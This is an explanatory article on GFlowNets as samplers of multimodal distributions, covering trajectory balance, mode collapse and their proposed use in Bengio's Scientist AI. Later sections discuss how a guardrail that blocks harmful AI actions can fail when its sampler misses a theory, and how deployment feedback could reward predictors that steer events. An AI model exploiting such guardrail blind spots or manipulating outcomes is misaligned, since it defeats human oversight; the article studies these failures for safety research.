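# GFlowNets as samplers of distributions with many separated modes

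## What does a GFlowNet learn to do?

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, is a neural network that builds an object one step at a time, drawing each step at random from probabilities it has learned. Training adjusts those probabilities so that the network produces each finished object with probability proportional to a score, called the reward. The object may be a molecule, a string of symbols or a diagram of causes and effects. *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (Bengio, Jain and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method for drug discovery, where chemists want a varied batch of candidates to test in the laboratory because the score that ranks them is only a rough guide. GFlowNets have since become a general tool for sampling from probability distributions. One proposal uses them to generate hypotheses in Scientist AI, a design for an AI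 that explains the world without pursuing goals.

### Sampling when the total is unknown

The reward R(x) of an object x is a positive number that a computer can work out once the object is complete. The target distribution gives x the probability R(x)/Z, where Z, the partition function, is the sum of R(x) over all possible objects. One reward is usually quick to compute, but the sum usually isn't, because it can have a huge number of terms (about 10^16 in the molecule problem of 2021). Bayesian statistics has the same difficulty. If x is a hypothesis and R(x) is its prior probability times the likelihood of the data under it, then R(x)/Z is the posterior probability of x, and Z is a sum over every hypothesis. A GFlowNet with that reward learns to sample from the posterior, as Bengio, Malkin and Jain (2022) explain in a tutorial on the method.

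The standard way to sample without knowing Z is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). In its simplest form, the program holds one object x and proposes a small random change that would turn it into y. It always accepts the change if y has the higher reward, and otherwise accepts it with probability R(y)/R(x). Z cancels out of this ratio. In the long run the chain visits each object in proportion to its reward, but this can take a very large number of steps.

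For example, a chain might move along a row of seven cells with rewards 1000, 100, 10, 1, 10, 100 and 1000, proposing a step left or right with equal chance. Each end cell holds 45% of the target probability. Between the left end and the middle, the chain accepts one in ten proposed steps down and every proposed step back up. The right end is only six steps from the left, but the chain takes about 4,900 steps on average to reach it. Adding a cell with reward 10,000 at each end raises the average to about 49,000. Anyone who stopped the chain after a few hundred steps would usually conclude that the target has one peak.

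*MCMC Methods for Multi-modal Distributions* (Łatuszyński, Moores and Stumpf-Fétizon, 2025) gives the general form of this argument. Any chain that makes only local moves has to take many downhill steps in a row to cross a valley, and at each step it is more likely to move back towards the peak it came from. The difficulty grows exponentially with the depth of the valley, which increases as the peaks move apart and, typically, as the number of dimensions rises. Jumping directly from peak to peak would avoid the valley, but this requires knowing where the peaks are, and even then a simple jump proposal fails in high dimensions.

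What matters is the width of the gaps, more than the size of the whole landscape. Qin (2026), in *Decomposition Bounds for MCMC with Mixture Targets*, studied targets made of p equal bumps along a path, with neighbours at most a distance κ apart. The bound on the number of steps grows as p³ · exp(Lκ²/4), where L limits how sharply the bumps curve. A long line of overlapping bumps is therefore affordable and a single wide gap may not be. (Qin's result is an upper bound, so it guarantees speed where gaps are small; the proof that wide gaps really do slow a local chain down comes from arguments like that of Łatuszyński and colleagues.)

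MCMC also has better tools than the plain local walk. Tempering lets the chain spend part of its time on flattened copies of the target, where the valleys between modes are shallower, and Qin notes that the computation it needs can grow far more slowly with the distance between modes. *Conditions for rapid mixing of parallel and simulated tempering on multimodal distributions* (2009) gives conditions that guarantee fast mixing when the modes are symmetric, but points to counterexamples where the same conditions don't guarantee it for asymmetric modes.

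A GFlowNet builds every sample from scratch instead of walking from one to the next, so two successive samples can land on separate peaks without crossing the valley between them. It is called an amortized sampler because most of the computation happens during training, after which each sample takes only a short run of construction steps. According to Bengio in *GFlowNets for Bayesian Inference*, this avoids the problem of mixing between modes but requires an exploratory training policy to discover the modes in the first place. Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues (2021) argue in *GFlowNet Foundations* that the advantage depends on the peaks following some pattern, so that a network trained on a few of them can predict where others lie. If the peaks lie at random, a GFlowNet should not be expected to do much better than MCMC, because training would have to visit every region to learn its reward.

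### Construction graphs, policies and flows

A GFlowNet builds objects step by step on a construction graph. The graph's points are partial objects, or states, starting from an empty state s₀. Its arrows are the permitted steps, such as adding one atom or one symbol, and they form no cycles. A path from s₀ to a finished object is a complete trajectory, written τ. The forward policy P_F(s′ | s) is the network's probability of moving from state s to state s′, and the probability of a complete trajectory, P_F(τ), is the product of the probabilities of its steps.

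In most problems, many paths lead to the same object. The tutorial's example is a Lego boat, which a child can build in a huge number of orders. The probability that the network produces the boat is the sum of P_F(τ) over all those orders, which usually has far too many terms to compute.

Choosing each step in proportion to the total reward of everything still reachable after it is the most obvious method, but it fails because many paths can lead to the same object. Bengio and colleagues proved that this method samples an object x in proportion to n(x)R(x), where n(x) is the number of paths that lead to x and R(x) is its reward. It would therefore oversample large molecules relative to small ones, because large molecules can be assembled in more orders.

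The cure is to divide each object's reward among its paths before adding anything up. The backward policy P_B(s | s′) does the dividing. It gives probabilities for undoing a step: from state s′, which of the possible previous states s to return to. Starting at x and undoing steps at random, one retraces path τ with probability P_B(τ | x), so path τ receives the share R(x) · P_B(τ | x) of the reward. The flow F(s) of a state is the total of these shares over all paths that pass through s. All paths start at s₀, so F(s₀) = Z. The flow along a single arrow, F(s → s′), follows the same definition, and the correct forward policy takes each arrow in proportion to its flow:

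P_F(s′ | s) = F(s → s′) / F(s)

The usual picture is water in pipes. An amount Z enters at the top and splits at every junction, and an amount R(x) comes out at outlet x.

### The trajectory balance condition

The network cannot compute these flows by tracing every path, so training works with a condition that it can check on one path at a time. For a path τ that ends in x, trajectory balance (TB) requires

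Z · P_F(τ) = R(x) · P_B(τ | x)

Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, proposed the condition as a training objective and proved that a network which satisfies it on every complete path samples exactly from the target. The proof takes a few lines. Fix an object x and add up the condition over all the paths that end in x. On the left, Z is a common factor, and the terms P_F(τ) add up to P(x), the probability that the network produces x. On the right, R(x) is a common factor, and the terms P_B(τ | x) add up to 1, because undoing steps from x always leads back to s₀ along one path or another. So

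Z · P(x) = R(x)

Summing Z·P(x) = R(x) over all objects x gives Z on the left, because the probabilities P(x) sum to 1. Z is therefore the sum of all rewards, and the GFlowNet samples each object with probability P(x) = R(x)/Z.

The last step explains how the method copes without knowing Z. Training treats Z as one more adjustable number alongside the weights of the network, and only its true value lets the condition hold on every path. The loss for a path is the squared logarithm of the ratio between the two sides:

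L(τ) = ( log [ Z · P_F(τ) / ( R(x) · P_B(τ | x) ) ] )²

Each training step samples a path, computes this loss, and adjusts Z and the forward policy to reduce it. The designer can train the backward policy too, or fix it, for instance by making every possible previous state equally likely. Both options work because each backward policy has exactly one forward policy that satisfies the condition.

The behaviour policy is the process that supplies the training paths. Training is on-policy if the paths come from the current forward policy and off-policy otherwise. Off-policy paths might come from a version of the policy with extra randomness or from a store of known good objects. The proof holds in both cases, as long as every path has some chance of being sampled.

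Related losses apply the same balance condition at other scales. Flow matching, the original 2021 loss, compares the flow into each state with the flow out of it. Detailed balance, from *GFlowNet Foundations*, compares F(s) · P_F(s′ | s) with F(s′) · P_B(s | s′) for a single step. Subtrajectory balance applies the comparison to any stretch of a path, so detailed balance and TB are its shortest and longest cases. *Learning GFlowNets From Partial Episodes For Improved Convergence And Stability* (Madan, Rector-Brooks et al., 2023) developed it into a practical loss. TB uses the reward to update every step of a path at once, but its updates are noisier. *Adaptive Teachers for Amortized Samplers* (Kim, Choi et al., 2024) describes TB as a popular default, and *$f$-Trajectory Balance* (2026) extends it to a family of losses that can also tune language models.

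### A two-bit example

Suppose the objects are the strings 00, 01, 10 and 11, with rewards 1, 1, 1 and 5. The rewards sum to Z = 8, so a correct sampler produces 11 with probability 5/8 and each of the other strings with probability 1/8. Construction starts from two blanks, □□, and each step fills one blank with a 0 or a 1. Every string has two paths, since either bit can be written first.

Let the backward policy erase either bit with probability 1/2. Each string then sends half its reward back along each of its two paths. The arrows into 11 carry a flow of 5/2 each, and the six other arrows into finished strings carry 1/2 each. Adding up the flow through each half-built string gives the whole solution:

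| Half-built string | Flow | Chance of going there from □□ | Chances for the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0□ | 1 | 1/8 | 00: 1/2; 01: 1/2 |
| 1□ | 3 | 3/8 | 10: 1/6; 11: 5/6 |
| □0 | 1 | 1/8 | 00: 1/2; 10: 1/2 |
| □1 | 3 | 3/8 | 01: 1/6; 11: 5/6 |

The network reaches 11 through 1□ with probability 3/8 · 5/6 = 5/16 and through □1 with the same probability, for a total of 5/8. For the path □□ → 1□ → 11, the forward side of the TB condition is 8 · 3/8 · 5/6 = 5/2 and the backward side is 5 · 1/2 = 5/2.

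The flow through 1□ is 3, although the strings reachable from it have rewards 1 and 5, which sum to 6. The other half of that total flows through □0 and □1. In general, F(s) is not the sum of the rewards reachable from s. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a similar small graph.

The flow through a state does equal that sum when every state has only one predecessor. If the backward policy always erases the right-hand bit first, construction runs from left to right, the flows through 0□ and 1□ become 2 and 6, and the first step goes to 1□ with probability 3/4. The final probabilities stay the same, since 3/4 · 5/6 is again 5/8. Language models generate text in this fixed order, so the backward policy drops out of the formula for them.

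### Modes, rugged targets and two measures of mismatch

A mode is a region of high probability, and modes are separated if regions of low probability lie between them. Whether two objects are neighbours depends on the chosen moves or measure of distance. For a GFlowNet, the number of separated modes matters less than how well the position of one mode can be inferred from the others. Here, a rugged target is one with many separated modes whose positions are hard to infer from one another.

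One of the test problems in *Trajectory balance* falls somewhere in between. The objects are strings of 120 bits, and the reward rises as a string gets closer to one of 60 hidden strings. Each hidden string is a random sequence of fifteen 8-bit words drawn from a list of five. A network that has found a few hidden strings could learn the five words, which would cut the search from 2^120 strings to about 30 billion. But the strings it has found don't indicate which of the remaining combinations are also hidden strings.

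To measure how far a sampler is from its target, this literature mostly uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which comes in two directions. With p(x) for the target's probability and q(x) for the sampler's,

reverse KL = sum over x of q(x) · log( q(x)/p(x) )

forward KL = sum over x of p(x) · log( p(x)/q(x) )

The reverse KL averages over the sampler's distribution q, and the forward KL averages over the target distribution p. Both are zero only if q and p are equal, but they penalize a missing mode very differently. For example, a sampler for the two-bit target that produces 11 with probability 0.01 and the other three strings with equal probability has a reverse KL of 0.92 and a forward KL of 2.2, using natural logarithms. If the probability of 11 falls to one in a million, the reverse KL rises only to 0.98, while the forward KL rises to 8.0. Once a sampler has almost lost a string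 that holds five eighths of the target's probability, the reverse KL therefore adds almost no penalty for losing the rest.

*GFlowNets and Variational Inference* (2022) proves that when paths come from the current forward policy, the average trajectory balance (TB) update to that policy points in the same direction as the update that would reduce the reverse KL divergence over whole paths. On-policy training therefore responds weakly to modes the sampler seldom visits, which can cause mode collapse. Off-policy training removes this equivalence and lets the behaviour policy sample neglected regions more often. It does so without the corrective reweighting of samples that older variational methods need, which can make updates very noisy.

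Real training never brings the loss to zero on every path, so the exact theorem doesn't establish how good a trained sampler is. *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) bounds the sum of the two KL divergences by a constant times the square root of the average loss multiplied by a coverage factor. The factor is large when the paths on which forward and backward probabilities disagree rarely appear in training, and infinite when some of them never do, in which case a low loss guarantees nothing. With the two-bit target, for example, a sampler that had learned Z = 3 and produced only 00, 01 and 10, in equal shares, could have a loss of exactly zero on every path it drew.

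### The first test problems

The 2021 paper tested the method on two problems that later work has often reused. One is a grid in several dimensions. Each walk starts in one corner, raises one coordinate by one at each step, and ends with a stop action. The reward is high near the corners of the grid and has a very low value, R₀, everywhere between them. A grid with n dimensions has 2^n modes.

The usual small version of the grid has four dimensions with eight positions along each, or 4,096 cells. With Whitammer and colleagues' reward formula and R₀ = 0.001, the 16 corner regions cover about 6% of the cells and hold about 98% of the probability. On the original version of this grid, a standard MCMC sampler needed exponentially more samples than the GFlowNet to reach a given accuracy, and took much longer to visit every mode even once as R₀ fell. Z is easy to compute at this size, so accuracy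 can be measured against the true distribution. But the grid is about as far from rugged as a target with 16 separated modes can be, because the corners follow a simple rule and most of what a network learns about one coordinate applies to the others.

The other problem is to assemble small molecules from building blocks, with between 100 and 2,000 choices at each step. The reward is a second network's prediction of how strongly a molecule binds to a particular protein, scaled so that the best molecule in that network's training data scores 10. Training used up to a million molecules, and one step in twenty was random to encourage exploration. In the best run, the GFlowNet found 2,339 different molecules that scored above 8, only 39 of which were already in the second network's training data. Bengio and colleagues counted a mode as a distinct Bemis–Murcko scaffold (a molecule's ring systems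 and the links between them) with at least one molecule above a set reward. By that count, the GFlowNet found more than 1,500 modes above 8, while MARS, an MCMC method built for molecules, found fewer than 100.

That result was striking in 2021. It is evidence that the network can find many skeletons, but little evidence that it samples them in the right proportions, since a sampler can find a great many skeletons and still give them the wrong probabilities. Nobody can sum the rewards of 10^16 molecules, so nobody knows how many such skeletons exist or how much of the total reward the network missed.

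### One target or many

In both of these problems the network learns a single target. The reward function doesn't change during training, and the network can train on any region as often as the behaviour policy visits it. Even if the network never finds a regularity, it can still memorize what it has seen. Memorizing is enough for the two-bit strings, because the network only has to store the dozen probabilities in the table.

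An instance-conditioned sampler has a harder job. It receives a description c of a new problem, such as a fresh dataset, and must sample that problem's own target, with no further training. Bengio and colleagues define such conditional GFlowNets by letting every quantity depend on c, so that the balance condition reads

Z(c) · P_F(τ | c) = R(x | c) · P_B(τ | x, c)

The proof holds unchanged for each c, but the network has more to learn. Z was a single number and is now a function of c, whose value at a new c is the sum of rewards for a problem the network wasn't trained on. A conditional version of the two-bit sampler would take any four rewards as input, and to choose its first step correctly it would have to add up the right ones and divide by the total. This is easy with four rewards, but with strings of 50 bits and rewards defined by a formula, the same sums have about 10^15 terms.

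The word "amortized" applies to both kinds of sampler but means something different for each. For a fixed target, it means that one training run serves many samples. Kim and colleagues use the broader sense, describing amortized inference as the reuse of one computational module across many data points instead of a separate inference for each. A sampler that proposes explanations for new observations has to be amortized in this second sense, and success on a fixed grid or a fixed protein does not establish that it is. In those experiments, the network had up to a million tries at the same target it was later tested on. It has had no tries at a new instance, so any information it has about where the modes lie must come from the description c and from regularities shared with earlier problems.

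## What would a Scientist AI use such a sampler for?

Scientist AI would answer questions by estimating how probable statements are. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed it as a safer alternative to AI agents. It would help scientists form and test hypotheses, and serve as a guardrail that estimates the chance that another AI's proposed action would cause harm and blocks the action if the chance is too high. A larger group around Bengio revised the design in 2026. Both versions get their probabilities by weighing many possible explanations of the same data, and a GFlowNet is one candidate for generating those explanations.

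### The 2025 design

The 2025 design combines a world model, which generates theories that could explain a body of data, with an inference machine, which uses the theories to answer questions. Each theory is a causal model, a set of statements in ordinary or formal language about what causes what.

The world model should sample theories from the Bayesian posterior, so the reward R(T) of a theory T is again its prior P(T) times the likelihood P(D | T) of the data D. The prior favours short theories, and halves with each extra bit needed to write the theory down. A theory ten bits longer than its rival therefore starts out 1,024 times less probable, and has to make the data 1,024 times more likely to draw level. Bengio, in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, had earlier suggested the same weighting. The inference machine then estimates the probability of an answer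 y to a question x by averaging over theories:

P(y | x, D) = sum over T of P(T | D) · P(y | x, T)

No computer could list every theory, so neural networks have to approximate both the posterior and the average. Bengio and colleagues name GFlowNet objectives as one way to train these networks, alongside related methods such as diffusion models. They consider MCMC too slow and inaccurate, partly because it has trouble moving between modes. In *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML*, Bengio described the general aim as amortizing an expensive search.

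For a fixed dataset, the world model has a single target, but the inference machine has to be instance-conditioned because each question is new. It would learn largely from synthetic examples that the world model generates. The 2025 proposal would also use GFlowNets to help choose experiments for humans to carry out. The more an experiment's results are expected to narrow down the theories, the more often a generator would propose it.

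A GFlowNet's loss reaches zero on every path only when it samples from the correct distribution. Bengio and colleagues therefore conclude that more computation should bring the answers closer to one well-defined value. But they add that researchers had tried these methods only on single-domain theories short enough for a network much smaller than a frontier AI to generate. Nobody had yet shown how to scale them further.

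Scale also makes the reward harder to compute. P(D | T) for a theory about some part of the world is a sum over everything the theory mentions but the data leave out. The 2025 plan is to have the inference machine estimate this sum. Bengio and colleagues expect it to score a theory too low when the theory's predictions take a lot of computation, and they give this as a reason why approximate chemical theories would outweigh quantum physics for large molecules. So a sampler could match its reward perfectly and still rarely sample a correct theory that the inference machine had scored too low.

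### Theories that the sampler never finds

Bengio and colleagues' 2025 proposal discusses the risk of missing a mode. It compares training to trying to find all the mountains in the world with poor sight and only an altimeter. Each spot on the map is a theory, and its altitude is the theory's probability. Patterns among the mountains already found may suggest where to look next, and luck may help too. But "there is never any guarantee" of finding them all without visiting every spot, and trying every theory would take more computation than is feasible.

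A network can miss a mode without any sign of it in the loss, as the two-bit sampler did when it never produced 11. More computation then helps only if some of it reaches the missing region, which limits the convergence claim.

Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the system all existing human theories to evaluate, so that it would not overlook one that its own search had failed to find. This would not help with theories that nobody has proposed, but they point out that human science has the same limitation.

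They treat a sampler that finds a mode but gets its shape slightly wrong as an easier problem. They address it by putting a confidence interval around each predicted probability and using a stricter threshold when the interval is wide. This works only if the interval reflects the error. An error estimator trained on the same samples may have no information about a theory the sampler never produced, and could give a narrow interval around the wrong number.

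### A missed theory and a guardrail

Suppose two theories, A and B, are equally simple and fit the data equally well, so each has a posterior probability of 1/2. According to A, a proposed action has a 90% chance of causing harm. According to B, it has none. The correct estimate is

0.5 · 0.9 + 0.5 · 0 = 0.45

A guardrail with a 10% threshold would block the action. But if the sampler has lost theory A, the estimate is 0% and the guardrail allows the action.

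Bengio and colleagues use a case like this to argue for the Bayesian approach. When either explanation fits the data, ordinary training does not favor keeping both, whereas the Bayesian objective does. But a sampler that has collapsed onto B is as overconfident as a network that learned only B.

The collapse doesn't have to be complete. If the sampler produces A with probability q, its estimate of harm is 0.9q, which is below 10% whenever q is less than 1/9. Drawing more theories helps little. With q = 0.001, a hundred draws would all be B about 90% of the time. Their agreement would look like good evidence that the action was safe, because even ten independent draws from the correct posterior would all be B only about once in a thousand attempts.

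A stricter guardrail needs a sampler that covers very small modes as well as large ones. With a threshold of one in 10,000, which an operator might want for a catastrophic harm, a theory like A could justify blocking the action even if its posterior probability were only slightly above one in 9,000. The 2025 proposal also allows a guardrail to block any action that is harmful under some plausible interpretation of its safety rules. The exact proportions then matter less, but the sampler still has to produce the relevant interpretation at least once.

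Losing theory B instead would raise the estimate to 90%. The guardrail would still block the action, so the mistake would do no harm here, but making it often would lead the guardrail to block many useful actions.

### The Predictor and the Explainer

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) reorganized the design around a Predictor. Given a statement y and a context x, the Predictor returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the posterior probability of y. It trains on a fixed dataset that separates established facts from claims. For example, the dataset may record that the Flat Earth Society claims on its website that the Earth is accelerating upward. This record is evidence that the society made the claim, and the Predictor must separately estimate whether the claim is true.

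A second network, the Explainer, proposes latent statements, which are relevant to the question but not settled by the data. If the question is whether a mathematical conjecture holds, these statements might be the steps of a proof sketch. The Predictor evaluates whether each statement is true, and the system can average its answers over several sets of proposed statements.

This arrangement makes a missed explanation less damaging than in the 2025 design. For any latent statement z,

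P(y | x) = P(z | x) · P(y | x, z) + P(not z | x) · P(y | x, not z)

An exact Predictor would therefore give the same answer whichever statements the Explainer chose. If z is "theory A is correct", the formula gives the 45% from the example. If the Explainer never proposes z, the Predictor can still answer directly, and a well-trained one would still give 45%. But the Explainer's proposals determine which latent statements the Predictor is trained on, so the Predictor's estimates could be poor for statements the Explainer persistently omits. This risk is lower for claims made by sources, because the Explainer must always include the truth of each such claim among its proposals.

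GFlowNets have only a small place in this version. Bengio and colleagues require a training objective that is zero at the correct posterior and positive everywhere else, but they don't specify one. In a footnote, they cite a GFlowNet for causal graphs as an early implementation. They also compare the Explainer's proposals to chains of thought, and one of their examples is a language model fine-tuned with a GFlowNet objective. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe Scientist AI without mentioning GFlowNets. A GFlowNet is now one possible way to build the system, but any learned Explainer would still have to find the explanations that matter.

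The revision also changes the guardrail's test, which now compares the log-odds of harm if the system releases an answer with the log-odds if it withholds the answer. The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)). If releasing an answer raises the chance of harm from 1% to 45%, the log-odds rise by about 4.4. A Predictor that ignored the dangerous explanation could give the same log-odds in both cases.

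In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues prove that as training continues, confident errors of this kind become rare among the questions the system will face. An example is the Predictor giving a probability below 10% when the correct posterior is above 20%. The proof assumes that the Predictor converges to the posterior on those questions, so it can't establish that training will find every important explanation.

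Bengio and colleagues' main safety theorem addresses a different danger, a Predictor that underestimates harm in a coordinated way across many questions. It bounds the chance of getting such a Predictor by the product of two numbers: the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of loss before training, and the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. They argue that both should be small enough for the product to be tiny. The theorem does not cover uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computation. Missing a theory would normally be such a mistake, so protection against it depends on the argument for accuracy.

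### Training on samples without feedback from the world

A GFlowNet often trains on objects it has just generated. This is compatible with the 2026 design, which forbids feedback from a Predictor's deployed outputs into its training, because a computer calculates the score R(T) of each generated theory T from the prior and a stored dataset. The score doesn't depend on whether anyone reads the theory or what they do about it. The samples affect which theories training examines, and therefore which errors it corrects, but they don't change the target distribution.

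Training on feedback from deployment could, over time, favour Predictors that steer events. Suppose a Predictor forecasts that a bank will fail, and the bank fails because the forecast frightens customers into withdrawing their money. Training that rewarded accuracy after the event would reward the forecast for helping to make itself true. With a fixed dataset, the bank's failure would not affect training. Bengio and colleagues also forbid developers from choosing between saved versions of the network by their effects after deployment.

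Even with the ban, the system's outputs can influence later data. Records of what happened to the bank may enter a larger dataset for a future training run, where they count as ordinary observations. In the 2025 design, a theory's score can also change as the inference machine improves, because that network estimates the likelihoods. These changes come from computation on stored data, not from the effects of releasing a theory.

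These rules remove an incentive to manipulate the world, but they don't ensure coverage. A sampler that trains only on its own output can stop sampling a theory even if it has no contact with the world.

### Sampling causal graphs

The closest existing work to the proposed world model uses GFlowNets to sample causal graphs, whose arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. There are 25 such graphs on three labelled variables, 29,281 on five, about 780 billion on eight and about 2 × 10^72 on twenty.

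Even unlimited data may leave several graphs equally probable. If X and Y are correlated, a graph in which X causes Y and one in which Y causes X can fit passive observations equally well. But the two graphs imply different results for actions, since forcing X to change affects Y only in the first. Competing theories like A and B in the guardrail example are therefore normal in causal inference.

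*Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* (Deleu, Góis and colleagues, 2022) introduced DAG-GFlowNet to sample from the posterior over these graphs. Construction starts with no arrows and adds one at a time, skipping any that would close a loop. The reward of a graph G is P(D | G) · P(G). The network may stop at any point, because every partial graph is also a valid finished graph. This allows a useful shortcut. The flow that stops at G must equal its reward, so

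F(G) · P_F(stop | G) = R(G)

Substituting this into the detailed balance condition removes the flows. For a graph G′ that adds one arrow to G, the condition becomes

R(G) · P_F(G′ | G) · P_F(stop | G′) = R(G′) · P_B(G | G′) · P_F(stop | G)

The network then only has to learn its forward policy, without estimating Z or F separately. Training requires just the ratio of the two rewards, which with the usual scores depends only on the variable the new arrow points to.

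Deleu and colleagues tested the method on simulated and real data, including data from experiments that intervened on some of the variables. *Joint Bayesian Inference of Graphical Structure and Parameters* (Deleu, Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to sample a graph together with the parameters of its causal relationships. Deleu's thesis, *Generative Flow Networks* (2025), compares the learned distributions with exact posteriors on small graphs, and covers simulated networks of 20 variables and measurements of signalling proteins in cells. The exact comparisons are the most informative about missing modes, but they are possible only when there are few enough graphs for a computer to list them all.

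Later work has also used these posteriors to test remedies for mode collapse. In *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* (2025), three algorithms performed competitively on graphs of five to eight variables, and none was consistently best. Graphs of this size may be too easy to show differences between the methods.

*GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Jain, Deleu and colleagues, 2023) proposed using such posteriors to choose the next experiment. The survey *From topology learning to graph generation* (2026) says that GFlowNets often explore the posterior much faster than MCMC. That advantage applies to drawing many graphs for one dataset, because new data change the target distribution. Even a graph of 20 variables is far simpler than a theory that combines physics, biology and human behaviour.

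### Objections to the inference plan

AI safety researchers who discussed Bengio's earlier plan questioned whether it would improve on an ordinary ensemble, a group of networks trained from different random starting points. They argued that each network is already roughly a sample from a posterior, so a few networks would capture most of the benefit. Defenders replied that representing the posterior accurately might take an extremely large ensemble. If ten networks were independent posterior samples, all ten would miss a theory with a 5% posterior probability about 60% of the time.

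The critics doubted that such improbable theories would be useful. One such theory might predict harm whenever humans couldn't understand an action, and a guardrail that acted on it would block almost everything. An operator with an explicit posterior could set how probable a theory must be before the guardrail considers it. But this threshold wouldn't separate sound improbable warnings from unsound ones, so setting it high enough to exclude unreasonable theories could also exclude one that correctly predicts a real danger.

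Another objection applies even to a perfect sampler. A theory might predict every sensor reading correctly without containing anything that a human could recognize as "people were hurt". Extracting such knowledge from a network is called eliciting latent knowledge, and several critics thought it harder than the inference itself. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio answered that the latent variables would be statements in natural language, so people could ask about them directly. Bengio and colleagues concede in the 2026 paper that this solves only part of the problem, because a network may contain knowledge that it can't express in words.

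Passive observations alone may never show which of the two graphs linking X and Y is correct, and critics have also argued more generally that an AI can't learn what causes what just by reading data. A Bayesian system doesn't have to choose between the graphs. It can report that both remain possible, learn from records of past experiments, and suggest a new experiment for humans to run. Until someone runs it, the system's caution depends on keeping both graphs in its posterior.

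The most direct challenge to the guarantees is that exact inference is intractable, and the accuracy results hold only in the limit of infinite data and computation. Bengio and colleagues reply that such limits are standard in learning theory, and that a guardrail can leave a margin for error and withhold answers when uncertainty is large. If an estimate could be wrong by at most three percentage points, a guardrail with a 10% limit could block anything above 7%. In the two-theory example, however, the estimate is wrong by 45 points. A margin protects against such an error only if someone knows how large it might be, and the 2026 paper leaves measuring this computational uncertainty to future work.

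## Why do samplers lose modes?

A GFlowNet can lose modes because it generates its own training data. Early in training it finds whichever high-reward region is easiest to reach, and training raises the probability of the paths that lead there. More of the next batch then comes from that region, so the next update also depends mostly on it. The network samples other regions less often and has fewer chances to learn their rewards.

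Lau, Vemgal and colleagues (2023), in *DGFN*, had already warned that a sampler's training data could become too peaked too quickly. Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Boosted GFlowNets*, describe the loop with a simple sum. They divide the paths into those that end in easy-to-reach modes and all the others. If Q is the behaviour policy's probability for each group, then

average loss = Q(easy) · (average loss on easy paths) + Q(hard) · (average loss on hard paths)

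Training soon brings the loss on the easy paths close to zero, and the remaining average loss is proportional to Q(hard), the probability of sampling a hard path. If hard paths have a loss of 100 and turn up once in 100,000 samples, they add only 0.001 to the average. Yet a loss of 100 means that the two sides of the balance condition differ by a factor of about 22,000.

Samplers sometimes find missing modes later in training. *GFlowState* (2026) presents a run of 10,000 iterations on a 20 × 20 grid with a mode near each corner. At first the network sampled only the mode nearest the start. It found the one in the opposite corner after about 4,500 iterations and the other two after about 5,000. The opposite corner is the farthest from the start, but the network probably found its mode before the other two because a walk that picks its direction at random tends to stay near the diagonal. How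 easily a sampler reaches a mode therefore depends on the construction steps as well as on distance.

### Why on-policy training behaves like the reverse KL

On average, on-policy TB gives the forward policy exactly twice the gradient of the reverse KL. The proof by Whitammer and colleagues in *GFlowNets and Variational Inference* starts from the logarithm inside the TB loss:

δ(τ) = log [ Z · P_F(τ) / ( R(x) · P_B(τ | x) ) ]

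The loss is δ(τ)², and the forward policy affects δ(τ) only through log P_F(τ). For a sampled path, the gradient with respect to the forward policy's parameters is therefore

∇L(τ) = 2 · δ(τ) · ∇ log P_F(τ)

On-policy training averages this over paths from P_F.

The reverse KL over paths is the average of δ(τ) under P_F, plus a constant that depends on how far the learned Z is from the true one. Changing the forward policy changes this average in two ways. It makes some paths more likely and others less, which contributes the average of δ(τ) · ∇ log P_F(τ). It also changes δ(τ) itself, which contributes the average of ∇ log P_F(τ). But that second average is always zero, because the probabilities of all paths sum to 1 whatever the parameters are. What remains is

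∇(reverse KL) = average of δ(τ) · ∇ log P_F(τ) = ½ · average of ∇L(τ)

For the same reason, adding a constant to δ(τ) changes nothing, so the result holds even when the learned Z is wrong. It applies only to the forward policy; a backward policy trained alongside it gets a different update.

On-policy TB and on-policy reverse KL also performed similarly in practice. Whitammer and colleagues trained samplers on causal graphs with five variables, where they could compute the exact posterior, and measured the mismatch with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. On-policy TB reached 0.277 and on-policy reverse KL 0.306. TB with more exploratory training paths reached about 0.0005, so the poor on-policy result came from the choice of paths rather than the TB loss.

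### A sampler that covers one of two modes

Suppose a target has two modes, A and B, that each hold half the probability. A sampler produces the objects in A in the right proportions and never produces anything in B. Every path it draws is then twice as likely as it should be. If the learned Z is half the true value, the two errors cancel:

(Z/2) · 2 · R(x) · P_B(τ | x) / Z = R(x) · P_B(τ | x)

The TB loss and its gradient are zero on every path the sampler draws. The reverse KL is log 2, or about 0.69, because the sampler gives every object it produces twice the correct probability. The forward KL is infinite. In *Boosted GFlowNets*, Dall'Antonia and colleagues prove the general version. If the average TB loss on a GFlowNet's own paths is zero, then, under a mild condition on the backward policy, its implied reward is correct for every object it can produce and zero for all others.

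A real network never reaches this state. Its last layer is normally a softmax, a function that turns scores into probabilities and never outputs zero, so mode B keeps some small probability q. The gradient always pushes q up towards 1/2, but it becomes extremely weak as q shrinks. The table shows this for a sampler in which a single parameter, the log-odds of B against A, controls q, and Z is set to minimize the average loss.

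| Probability q of mode B | Reverse KL | Size of reverse KL gradient | Average TB loss | Samples per visit to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (correct) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.045 | 0.21 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 0.685 | 0.0069 | 0.048 | 1,000 |
| 0.000001 | 0.693 | 0.000014 | 0.00019 | 1,000,000 |

From the second row down, the sampler gets worse while its average loss improves. In the last row, a batch of 1,000 paths has about one chance in a thousand of including B, so nearly every batch contains no sign of an error. When a batch does include B, one path has a loss of about 191, which causes a sudden large update instead of steady progress.

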